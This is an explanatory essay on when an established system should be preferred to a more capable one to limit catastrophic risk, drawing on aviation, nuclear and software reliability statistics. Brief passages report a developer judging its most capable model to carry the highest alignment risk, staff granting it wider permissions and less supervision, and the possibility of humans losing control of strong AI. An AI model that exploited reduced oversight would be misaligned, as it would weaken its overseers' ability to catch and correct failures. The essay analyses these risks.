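# Choosing a reliable system over a more capable one to reduce catastrophic risk

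## What the choice is and the argument for the reliable system

Choosing a reliable system over a more capable one means keeping a design that people have understood and used for years when a newer design could do more. The choice comes up wherever a failure could do very large harm, as in nuclear power, aviation and, more recently, AI. Airlines faced it in 1952, when they could keep flying propeller airliners, whose faults crews and mechanics knew, or buy the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, which flew faster, higher and more smoothly.

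De Havilland tested the Comet's fuselage more thoroughly than British rules required. The rules called for a proof test at 1.33 times working pressure, but the company tested at twice working pressure, according to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, an accident study by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Later, when regulators began to worry about metal fatigue (cracking under repeated loads), the company put the same prototype fuselage through another 16,000 pressure cycles, each representing one flight, until a crack at a window corner ended the test. The crack alarmed nobody because De Havilland planned on a life of 10,000 flights.

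In January 1954 a Comet that had made 1,290 pressurised flights broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. De Havilland modified every part it thought might have caused the crash, but it did not suspect cabin fatigue, and the fleet resumed flying on 23 March. Sixteen days later a Comet with only 900 flights broke up near Naples, killing 21 more people. Investigators then put the fuselage of another Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure until it tore at a window corner, after about 3,060 real and simulated flights. The prototype had lasted much longer because the company, as an extra precaution, had tested it at twice the working pressure, which changed the metal at the window corners and lengthened its fatigue life. No Comet that carried passengers had that treatment, so the prototype's results overstated how long those aircraft would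 last.

### The terms

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines the reliability of a component as the probability that it does what its specification requires, over time and under given conditions. The same definition works for a whole system. Its simplest formula is R(t) = e^(-λt), where t is the time in operation and λ is the failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards institute's engineering handbook, gives an example with λ = 0.01. The mean time to failure is 1/λ, or 100 hours, and the probability of a failure within those 100 hours is 0.632, so a machine with this failure rate has about a 37% chance of lasting that long.

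The formula holds only while λ stays constant, so it doesn't cover early failures or wear. The Comet's cabin, for example, was wearing out, and the chance of a rupture rose with every flight. An analyst who fitted a constant λ to the first 800 flights of each aircraft would have seen almost nothing wrong.

Capability is the range and difficulty of what a system can do when it works, such as the Comet's speed and altitude. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and a system can be unsafe even when every part does its job. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose landing legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded during descent. The legs and the software both worked, but the software treated the signal as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, uses the example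 of a gun in a column for Communications of the ACM. A gun fired in an empty desert is both reliable and safe, but the same gun fired in a crowded mall is unsafe even though it is just as reliable.

Reliability and safety can conflict. An operator who breaks a written procedure is unreliable in the strict sense, but operators have prevented accidents by doing so. Dulac and colleagues point out that operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant contributed to the 1979 accident by following their training.

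Catastrophic risk is the probability of very large harm that is hard to reverse, weighted by the size of the harm. A reactor accident that empties a region for decades is a clear example of such harm, and an airliner crash would be a small one.

A design fault is a mistake in the design, so it is present in every copy, like the squarish windows of the Comet airliner. When a part wears out or breaks in one copy, a spare can take over, but a spare is little use against a design fault because it has the same fault. The decision to launch the Space Shuttle Challenger rested partly on there being a second O-ring seal behind the first, but the failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second.

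A system's operating envelope is the range of conditions that engineers designed it for and that its track record covers. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can put off flying in bad weather, so their safety record from those years does not show how safe landings would be in a war.

### The argument and what would make it false

The case for the established system has four premises:

1. Many catastrophes come from design faults that nobody foresaw.
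2. Novel and complex designs hold more of these faults than familiar and simple ones.
3. Only operation reveals them.
4. People who forgo a benefit can usually have it later, while nobody can undo a catastrophe.

If all four hold, and both systems can do the job, the established one carries the lower catastrophic risk.

Unforeseen design faults cause some disasters. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, uses the term "epistemic accidents" for failures that happen because engineers relied on a well-founded assumption that was wrong. He argues that no procedure can find every such error before it causes a failure. But he also says that many accidents, perhaps most, come from avoidable organisational errors. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and early reports pointed to missing bolts. Downer, in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation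 Safety*, describes securing bolts as about the easiest safety task in the industry. The 737 family had been flying since the 1960s, but that long record did not prevent the error. In a field where most catastrophes are like that one, the premise that they come mainly from unforeseen design faults is false, and replacing a new design with an old one leaves the main cause in place.

Novelty and complexity are separate sources of trouble. Downer ties epistemic accidents to novelty. A panel made of a new composite material is simple, but engineers have decades of experience with how aluminium ages and none with the composite. The sociologist Charles Perrow tied a different kind of accident to complexity. In his "normal accidents", small failures that would be harmless alone combine in ways nobody planned for, in a system so tightly linked that operators have no time to work out what is happening.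 Sometimes the newer system is the less complex one, because a new design may be far simpler than the one it replaces, and an old system may have grown tangled through years of additions. The premise doesn't settle the choice in those cases. Downer also admits that there is no good measure of how innovative a design is.

Ground tests can also reveal such faults, so the claim that only operation does is wrong if taken literally. A tank test on an ordinary Comet fuselage found the aircraft's fault, but before the accidents nobody knew that this was the test to run. British rules began to require a previously unstressed cabin for fatigue tests only in 1956. A more defensible claim is that operation reveals the faults that testers do not know to look for.

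Downer's most detailed case study fits this version of the argument well. Boeing pressurised half a 737 fuselage 150,000 times, twice the design goal, and found no major cracks. In April 1988 a 737 built in 1969 and flown by Aloha Airlines lost an eighteen-foot strip of its cabin over Hawaii. Salt water had crept between imperfectly bonded sheets of metal, and small cracks had joined into a large one. Boeing's test piece was new, properly bonded and dry. The case also counts against the argument, because the 737 was an established aircraft and the fault took nineteen years to appear.

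Software is even harder to test. Leveson cites an estimate that TCAS, the system that warns pilots of a collision, has 10^40 possible states. A computer checking a billion states a second would need more than 10^23 years to check them all. The premise does not hold for systems small enough to check completely, or for familiar faults that a known test will catch. Few systems that could cause a catastrophe are that small. A design that exists only on paper has had no chance to fail, as Hyman Rickover, head of the US Navy's reactor programme, said of reactors in a 1953 memo.

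The asymmetry between delay and disaster is strongest for existential risks, those that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, observe that most risks have some level of reliability that is good enough. They argue that existential risks do not, because not even one such failure can be allowed. The asymmetry is weaker for lesser disasters. The Comet, for example, returned to airline service after four years as the Comet 4, and the whole industry had learned how pressurised fuselages fatigue.

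The argument assumes that the benefits of the more capable system can safely wait. This is false when the old system keeps killing people whom the new one would save, or when the benefit is available only for a limited time, as with a tool for stopping an epidemic that has already begun. The wait may also never end, because a design that nobody operates never builds a record. This last problem is awkward for anyone who makes the argument, since every established system was once new. Downer credits the reliability of today's airliners to decades of trial and error and hundreds of accidents. An industry can learn that way if each accident destroys one aircraft, but not if a single failure is the catastrophe. So the larger the worst possible accident, the stronger the reason to stay with the old system, and the harder it is to show that the new one is reliable.

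### Why capability often costs reliability, and why it need not

Complexity makes systems less reliable, partly because more parts can fail. If a machine needs all of its parts and they fail independently, its failure rate is the sum of theirs. A hundred parts that each fail once in a million hours make a machine that fails once in ten thousand hours. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and any pair can interact the way the Mars lander's legs and software did. Even parts added for safety can cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of zirconium fitted for that purpose inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues, who describe this accident, say that designers accept complex, tightly linked systems because these often do more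 and do it more efficiently.

Designers also tend to gain performance by reducing safety margins. An airliner that flies higher must hold a greater pressure difference across its skin, but each kilogram of extra metal takes the place of a kilogram of passengers or fuel. De Havilland calculated that the average stress near the window corners was less than half the metal's strength, but the peak stress at the corners was far higher. A large safety margin keeps that kind of mistake from causing a failure.

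A team with a fixed budget also examines each function less closely when there are more of them. The computer scientist Lui Sha expresses this in a formula in which reliability falls with complexity and rises with effort. A system that keeps gaining abilities keeps changing version, so each version accumulates fewer operating hours. Ten million hours on one version are much stronger evidence about that version than the same hours spread over ten versions.

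How much this matters depends on how reliable the system must be. Engineers count reliability in nines, so a 90% chance of success is one nine and 99.99% is four. Downer gives the example of a system that may fail once in 10,000 hours, whose engineers must understand whatever could go wrong in that time. For one more nine, they must understand events ten times rarer. He puts the mean time to failure of an airliner's critical systems above a billion hours, far beyond what tests and models can establish. Manufacturers reached that level by learning from failures while keeping the basic design stable, which meant delaying or giving up tempting new materials and architectures.

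Making a system more reliable does not always make it less capable. Round windows fixed the worst of the Comet's stress problem without reducing its speed. Dulac and colleagues argue that the most cost-effective safety measures often reduce complexity, and that simpler designs with looser links between parts can usually reach the same basic goals. Perrow, no optimist about technology, credited exotic new materials with helping to make modern aircraft safer. In AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika point to pretraining, in which developers first train a model on a large body of general data. Pretraining makes models more accurate and more robust to unusual conditions, though they add that a more intelligent model can also do more damage, so the net effect on safety is mixed. Designers have to trade reliability against capability only once they have run out of changes that improve both, which is rarely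 the case with a first version.

### Three questions that people run together

A service record can help to show whether one system is more reliable than another, meaning that it fails less often. How much harm a failure does is a separate question. De Havilland gave the Comet's structure a "safe life", a number of flights that it should survive before any major repair. Boeing assumed that the 707's structure would crack, so it included alternative paths for the load and barriers to stop or turn a crack. Two aircraft could crack equally often, but with fatal results for the passengers on only one of them. Barriers do not always contain the damage. The Aloha 737 had them and the tear ran far past them, although the aircraft still landed, with one person dead.

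Hendrycks and Mazeika break risk down into the hazard, exposure to it, and the vulnerability of those exposed. The owner of a chemical plant can reduce the risk by using a less poisonous chemical, building far from town, or giving the workers protective clothing, even if the plant leaks just as often.

It is harder still to tell which choice leaves the world safer overall, because the answer depends on what people do with the system and what they would have done without it. If a new design fails a fifth as often per hour and people use it ten times as much, the number of failures doubles. A system's own record also leaves out any accidents it prevents. When the authorities grounded the Comet in 1954, propeller airliners carried its passengers instead, so whether the grounding saved lives depends partly on how often those airliners crashed on the same routes.

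## Comparing the expected harm of the two systems

How often a system fails, how much damage each failure does and how many other accidents the system prevents can all go into one sum. In its simplest form, as in TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page of an engineering textbook, the sum is the yearly probability of an accident times the damage it does. To compare two systems, the sum must also include how much people use each one and what outside harm it prevents. The expected harm per year is then

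N × p × H + (1 − e) × q × L

Here N is the number of uses per year, p is the probability that a single use ends in catastrophe, and H is the resulting harm. The rest of the formula covers disasters that the system does not cause, which have yearly probability q and harm L. The system prevents a share e of these disasters.

For example, an airline that operates a million flights a year, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of a crash that kills all 100 people aboard, has an expected harm of 10 deaths a year. If some of its passengers would otherwise have driven, the calculation should also subtract the road deaths that the airline prevents.

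### How capability changes each term

A more capable system usually gets more use, which raises N. For example, autonomous driving can lower emissions per mile. But *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and the environment, cites an estimate that autonomous electric vehicles may emit about 8% more greenhouse gas than other electric vehicles, counting manufacturing, extra driving and new infrastructure. Total accidents can also rise with more use, even if the accident rate per use falls.

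A more capable model can also do more damage when it acts wrongly. In its April 2026 system card (a developer's account of a model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, the AI company Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had released, meaning roughly that its behaviour came closest to what the developers intended. Yet the company thought the model probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger because people hire seasoned guides for harder climbs in remoter places. A more capable model's methods are also harder for an ordinary user to follow, and people have reason to watch it less closely. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". This is a developer's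 judgement of its own product and is not based on a count of accidents.

A lower error rate may reduce the probability of catastrophe per use, but does not guarantee it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons for AI from past technological disasters, warns that people easily confuse better performance with better safety. Suppose a new model makes mistakes half as often as the old one, but its owners give it work in which a mistake is ten times as likely to be disastrous. The probability of catastrophe per use is then five times as high.

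Added capability can also raise e, the share of outside disasters that the system prevents. Some flight automation does this. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that a strong AI could help people make wiser decisions, although people could also lose control of it.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are fictional. An established system fails catastrophically with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year. The maker of a new system claims 1 in 1,000,000, but an analyst sees a 5% chance that the design contains an unforeseen fault, which would make the figure 1 in 100. For now, both systems get the same amount of use, their failures do the same harm, and neither prevents any outside disaster, so only the failure rates matter. The new system's expected rate is

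(0.95 × 0.000001) + (0.05 × 0.01) = 0.00050095

or about 5 in 10,000 a year, five times worse than the established system. The possible fault accounts for more than 99% of that total. Even if the design never failed without the fault, the answer would still be 5 in 10,000, so the maker gains almost nothing by improving the claimed rate further.

The maker gains much more by reducing the doubt. If d is the probability of the fault, the two systems are level when

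(1 − d) × 0.000001 + d × 0.01 = 0.0001

which gives a d of 0.0099, or about 1%. So the analyst has to be 99% sure that the fault is absent, and failure-free trials can supply some of that confidence. The severity of the fault matters as well. If the doubt stays at 5% but the fault would cause a catastrophe only once in 1,000 years, the new system's expected rate is about 5 in 100,000, half that of the established one.

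Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general form of this calculation. When a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they point out, that is the probability only if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument,

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the total risk of catastrophe is just over 1 in a million, or about a thousand times the report's figure.

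Ord and colleagues check an argument's theory, model and calculations separately for flaws. Calculation errors alone can be serious: NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. As a rough guide to how common errors are, the paper cites an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal got the scrutiny that the leading ones get. Hospitals make a dose error in about 1–2% of drug administrations. Neither figure is about reactors or aircraft, but they make it hard to justify less than 1% doubt about a safety claim that rests on a single analysis. A second, independent argument for safety reduces that doubt, because both arguments would have to be wrong.

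When a risk estimate is already close to zero, the true risk is more likely to be higher than lower, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues give this answer to the objection that uncertainty could just as well mean a lower risk, which they accept for ordinary estimates. For the same reason, the new system's claimed risk of 1 in 1,000,000 has more room to be an underestimate than the established system's 1 in 10,000.

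### Adding a disaster that the new system helps prevent

Suppose there is also an outside hazard, as harmful as a failure of either system, and the new system halves its probability. If the hazard's yearly probability is q without the new system, the established system's total is 0.0001 + q and the new system's is about 0.0005 + q/2. The totals are equal when q is about 0.0008, or 8 in 10,000 a year. Above that, the new system has the lower expected harm, even though the 5% doubt remains.

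If the outside disaster and a system failure are equally harmful, the break-even hazard is the new system's extra failure rate divided by the share of the hazard it prevents. A system that prevents only a tenth of the hazard breaks even when the hazard is about 40 in 10,000 a year. If the outside disaster is ten times as harmful as a system failure, a system that halves the hazard breaks even at 8 in 100,000 a year.

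The promised halving may not happen, so an analyst should discount it like any other promise. If it has a 50% chance of working and otherwise prevents nothing, the expected share prevented is a quarter, and the break-even hazard doubles to 16 in 10,000.

### What a single number leaves out

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each scenario forms a triplet with its probability and damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. They consider "probability times consequence" a misleading definition because it can treat a rare, enormous accident as equal to a frequent, small one. They prefer a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. If the curves for two designs cross, neither design is riskier at every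 level of damage.

Frequency, which an experimenter could measure over many trials, differs from probability, which describes what someone knows. In a long enough trial, the new system would fail at a rate of 1 in 100 if it has the fault and 1 in 1,000,000 if it does not, never at the overall probability of 5 in 10,000. If a hundred sites install the same design, there is a 95% chance that together they will suffer about one catastrophe in 10,000 years, and a 5% chance that they will suffer about one a year. Buying more copies does not average out the risk, because either all of them have the fault or none do.

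Which system looks safer can depend on the measure used. If nobody ever repaired or replaced either system, the average time to a catastrophe would be 10,000 years for the established system and about 950,000 years for the new one. But the chance of a catastrophe in the first century is about 1% with the established system and 3.2% with the new one, and the new system's cumulative risk stays higher for roughly the first 500 years. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the average time when they argue that one more nine of reliability against existential catastrophe would make civilisation last ten times as long on average. That is correct if the rate of catastrophe is known and constant. In this example, the new system's average comes almost entirely from the distant future in the case where it has no fault, so the average is a poor guide for people who need a machine for the next forty years.

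Kaplan and Garrick's method also shows a weakness in the case for the established system. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American analysis of reactor accidents, objected that no list of scenarios could be complete. Kaplan and Garrick agreed but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because a list of what could go wrong with the alternatives would be incomplete too. They proposed adding a category called "other" and giving it a probability. If the analyst in the example gives the established system the same 5% chance of a 1-in-100 fault, its expected rate rises to about 6 in 10,000 and the new system is slightly better.

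The argument for the established system therefore works only if there is less doubt about it than about the more capable system. Kaplan and Garrick explain why this is often the case. Each year without a surprise is evidence that the "other" category is small, and an established system has had more such years.

### Rules that give extra weight to the worst case

Nobody can directly measure the 5% chance of a fault, so some people prefer a rule that doesn't need it. The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. If the rule is applied to outcomes, it can't separate the two systems, because the worst case of each is a catastrophe. If it is applied to failure rates, it favours the established system, because that system's worst-case rate is 1 in 10,000 and the other's is 1 in 100. It would still favour the established system if the chance of a fault were one in a billion,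 so only proof that there is no fault could change the result.

Under the minimax regret rule, regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the alternative would have, and the better choice is the one with the smaller maximum regret. Without an outside hazard, keeping the established system when the new one has no fault adds a risk of 99 in a million a year. Buying the new system when it has the fault adds 9,900 in a million a year, so this rule also favours the established system.

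A still harsher rule comes from work on replacing old software. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, consider an assessor who knows the old system's probability of failure per demand, pA, and has confidence c that the new system is no worse. The new system's expected probability of failure could then be as high as

1 − (1 − pA) × c

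The bound assumes that the new system fails as often as the old one if it is no worse, and fails every time if it is worse. Suppose each year counts as one demand, the old system's failure probability, pA, is 1 in 10,000, and we are 95% confident that the new system is no worse. The bound is then about 5%, or 500 times the old rate. Even complete confidence only lowers the bound to the old rate. Littlewood and colleagues describe the result as extremely conservative.

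An outside hazard can still change which system is better under each of these rules. The table gives the yearly hazard above which the new system is better, if it halves the hazard and all the disasters are the same size.

| Rule | Outside hazard needed |
|---|---|
| Expected value | about 8 in 10,000 |
| Minimax regret | about 1 in 100 |
| Maximin, applied to failure rates | about 2 in 100 |
| Littlewood and colleagues' bound | about 1 in 10 |

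If the hazard is well below 8 in 10,000, the established system is the better choice under all four rules, so the analyst need not defend the choice of rule. Between 8 in 10,000 and 1 in 10, the rules give different answers, and the decision depends on how much one trusts the 5% figure. Expected value seems the better default when there is real evidence about the doubt, because it is the only rule that takes full account of that evidence.

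People can also give large disasters more than proportional weight, for example by squaring the number of deaths. This doesn't change the comparison when every disaster is the same size. If a failure of the new system kills ten times as many people as the outside disaster, squaring makes that failure count a hundred times as much. But if the outside disaster is the largest one, the weighting favours the new system, because only that system reduces it.

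*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay that compares AI with the Space Shuttle Challenger, argues that the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the probability that should count as a reason for caution. It considers the "Pascal's mugging" objection, that such a principle would forbid almost anything once somebody claimed a big enough disaster. It replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This answers the objection for AI if those estimates are sound, but it does not settle how small a probability people may ignore. The 5% in the worked example is large enough that this question does not arise.

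### Risk compensation

People may use a system more often or with less care because they think it is safe. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who studied the US government's car safety standards in 1975. He argued that drivers would respond to the extra safety by driving more intensely, and concluded that the standards had no overall effect. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on drugs that prevent HIV infection, says his results have since been proven wrong.

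Later research is mixed. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used location data from phones and other smart devices to compare Americans' movements before and after mask orders. People under the orders spent 11–24 fewer minutes at home on average and went to restaurants more, though Yan and colleagues could not tell whether transmission rose or fell overall. *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants wore an eye tracker attached to either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets scored higher on risk taking, although the helmet did not protect them from anything in the experiment.

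On the other side, the Dutch study *No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior* reached the conclusion in its title. Walker had also argued, based on his own rides, that helmets affect how drivers behave around cyclists, but *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing* re-analysed his data and found that it did not support the theory.

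Even when people compensate, they may not cancel the whole benefit. The stronger theory of risk homeostasis holds that people adjust their behaviour until they return to a preferred level of perceived risk. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* distinguishes that theory from ordinary compensation. It found that people stood closer to someone in a mask, but that the compensation was "at best partial".

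Masks and helmets are very different from reactors and AI models, so it helps to know when the effect appears. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review that lists four factors: how visible the safety measure is, how much people think it does, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have. A reactor operator who must follow a fixed procedure has little room to compensate, but a company can give a new AI model more work and less supervision whenever it likes, and saves money by doing so.

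Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview fits this pattern. The model seemed so reliable in testing and early use that staff used it quite broadly, often with wider permissions and less human involvement than earlier models had. The company admits that it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first deployed them internally. This is one company's account, and staff would have used the model more because it was more useful, even if nobody had thought it safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika raise a related worry that safety research could give companies a false sense of security and lead them to release models earlier. Competition between developers would add to the pressure to release early.

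In the worked example, compensation does little damage if the maker's claim is true, because the new system would fail a hundredth as often as the established one and people would have to use it a hundred times as much to lose the whole benefit. But people decide how much to use the system based on the failure rate they believe it has, while the harm depends on the real rate. If they triple their use because they believe the claim, the expected failure rate rises from 5 to 15 in 10,000 a year, and doubt about the claim must fall to about 0.3% before the two systems carry equal risk.

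## How much a failure-free record proves

A machine that fails once in every hundred uses has about a 5% chance of working 300 times in a row. So 300 uses without a failure don't rule out a 1% failure rate, though they make a much higher rate unlikely. The same kind of calculation shows how much a failure-free record can reduce doubt about a new system.

### The rule of three

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

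n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After n trials with no failures, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The same reasoning applies to a safety system, where each occasion on which the system has to act, such as an emergency shutdown of a reactor, is called a demand. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, gives the example of software that has met 4,602 demands without failing. That record supports 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 per demand.

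Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence in a bound means that if the true failure rate were worse than the bound, there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures. That is different from a 95% chance that the system is good. Suppose that of every 100 designs tested, 90 fail 1% of the time and ten never fail. About four of the 90 bad designs will complete 300 trials without a failure, as will all ten good ones, so roughly 30% of the designs that pass are bad.

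The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, that the testers notice every failure, and that nobody changes the system during the trials. The last condition is hard to meet with software, because developers keep repairing it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair could do. They think the only way to become confident in a repair is to run the repaired version for a long time without a failure.

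### The chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini prefer to ask how likely the system is to keep working. They use Bayesian statistics, which start from a "prior", the probabilities that someone assigns before seeing the evidence, and then update it. Suppose the system has a constant failure rate λ and the observer begins with no idea what λ is, so every value counts as equally plausible. A system with rate λ survives t0 hours with probability e^(-λt0). After t0 hours without a failure, the probability density for λ is therefore t0 × e^(-λt0). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over that density gives

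t0 / (t0 + t)

A system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Its chance of avoiding failure stays at 95% or higher for only about the next 53 hours.

This prior also gives a 95% probability that λ is below 3/t0, the same bound as the rule of three. Littlewood and Strigini admit that the prior is unrealistic, since engineers nearly always know something about what they have built. So they also worked out what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already have put that chance at 46%, so the 1,000 hours raised it by only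 four percentage points.

### One catastrophe in a billion hours

Aviation regulators want each catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) explains this figure. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, fly about ten million hours. If ten subsystems each have ten ways of causing a catastrophe, there are a hundred possible causes. For no catastrophe to be expected in the life of the fleet, each cause must have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour.

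The target is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a single failure condition at that limit would have about a 10% chance of occurring in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If all 100 of Rushby's causes were at the limit, such a fleet would have about ten catastrophes on average over that period.

By the rule of three, a direct demonstration would take three billion hours without a failure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. Testers would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single unit on test, about 114,000 years with ten units, and 114 years with 10,000. A useful test would take at least this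 long, because a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate. Butler and Finelli add that computers of this kind are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

Even if developers fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, the wait can still be impractically long. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would be enough. But the faults that remain late in testing rarely cause a failure, so finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last necessary fault ranged from about 45,000 to 680,000 years.

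Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total running time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Faster testing helps with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's million years of testing would take about 16 months. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so faster testing would save little time. Testers also still have to check whether each output was correct.

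Regulators have therefore approved flight software largely on the basis of how developers made it. According to Rushby, the guidelines in force when he wrote set 57 objectives for software whose failure would be "major", 65 if it would be "hazardous" and 66 if "catastrophic". The corresponding failure rates are about 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion per hour. He questions how eight more objectives could make software a hundred times more reliable, and how one more could do so again. Nobody has shown that the objectives produce those rates, though they may well lead to better software.

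### What prior knowledge can add

Since tests alone cannot support such claims, most of the confidence must come from what engineers know about the design. Builders of physical structures can learn a lot about a design by testing parts under more stress than they will meet in service, changing only a little from one design to the next, and keeping the design simple enough to analyse. Littlewood and Strigini argue that these methods work less well for software. A bridge that holds 100 tonnes will also hold 50, but a program that handles one input correctly may fail on another that looks almost the same.

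A company's earlier successes are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose it has used the same development method for n products, and all of them proved reliable enough. If every success rate for the method was equally plausible at the start, the chance that the next product will succeed is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or about 92%. In the invented comparison from the previous section, the analyst had a 5% doubt about the new system, which 18 successes out of 18 would justify. Reducing the doubt to 1% would take 98 successes out of 98. Littlewood and Strigini think even these estimates are probably optimistic, because the next product may differ from its predecessors in an important way. A company also has to know that its earlier products met the target, which takes a very long record if the target is one in a billion.

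An analyst can combine the method's track record with a failure-free test of the product. Littlewood and Strigini expect the combination to support a somewhat stronger claim than either alone, but not one several orders of magnitude stronger.

### Stating a prior without inventing it

A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone has beliefs that detailed, so analysts tend to choose a probability curve that looks reasonable or makes the mathematics easy. When the record contains few failures or none, the shape of that curve can determine the answer.

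Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem. The expert makes one limited statement, and the analyst finds the prior that fits it and gives the worst result. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 2,000 demands. Before any trials, the worst prior gives the same kind of very harsh bound as for replacing old software in the previous section, here about 1 in 95. The bound becomes much less harsh as soon as there is a failure-free record, because a system that always fails would fail the first trial. After only 50 demands without a failure, the worst case is about 1 in 1,745.

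However long the record grows, the result never gets below 1 in 2,000, because the expert gave no reason to believe in any lower rate. The limit disappears if the expert also sees some chance that the system has no faults. Confidence that it is fault-free then rises towards certainty as the successes accumulate, even if it started low. It is reasonable to believe that a short program might be fault-free if it has been formally verified, meaning proved mathematically to meet its specification, though Rushby warns that the specification itself can still be wrong. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rejects that belief for driverless cars because they rely on machine learning, which is imperfect, to do a complicated task.

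Bishop and colleagues describe how these questions came up at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor licensed in the 1990s. The software in its main protection system was originally required to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that the plant would still be safe enough at 1 in 1,000, partly because it could rely more on a simpler hardware backup. The regulators accepted the lower claim based on the quality of the software's development and extensive analysis of its code. Statistical tests later supported that claim with high confidence. The engineers succeeded by requiring less of the complex system, which gave them a figure they could test.

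### Littlewood and Strigini's view twenty years later

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found its basic message still valid. Some requirements had become even stricter. Sizewell B's overall protection system had needed a failure probability of 1 in 10 million per demand, while the one for a proposed British reactor, the EPR, needed 1 in a billion.

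Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. But once a test is long enough, the main doubts are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. Littlewood and Strigini were also disappointed that engineers had collected so little evidence about their own methods. For example, nobody kept count of how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

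They said that if they rewrote the paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident people can be in a claim. They also said they had set no fixed limit on how reliable anyone can show software to be. Other writers had commonly misread them as setting one, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per demand. They thought it absurd to apply the same limit to a few lines of code and to an air traffic control system.

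### How long the new system would have to run

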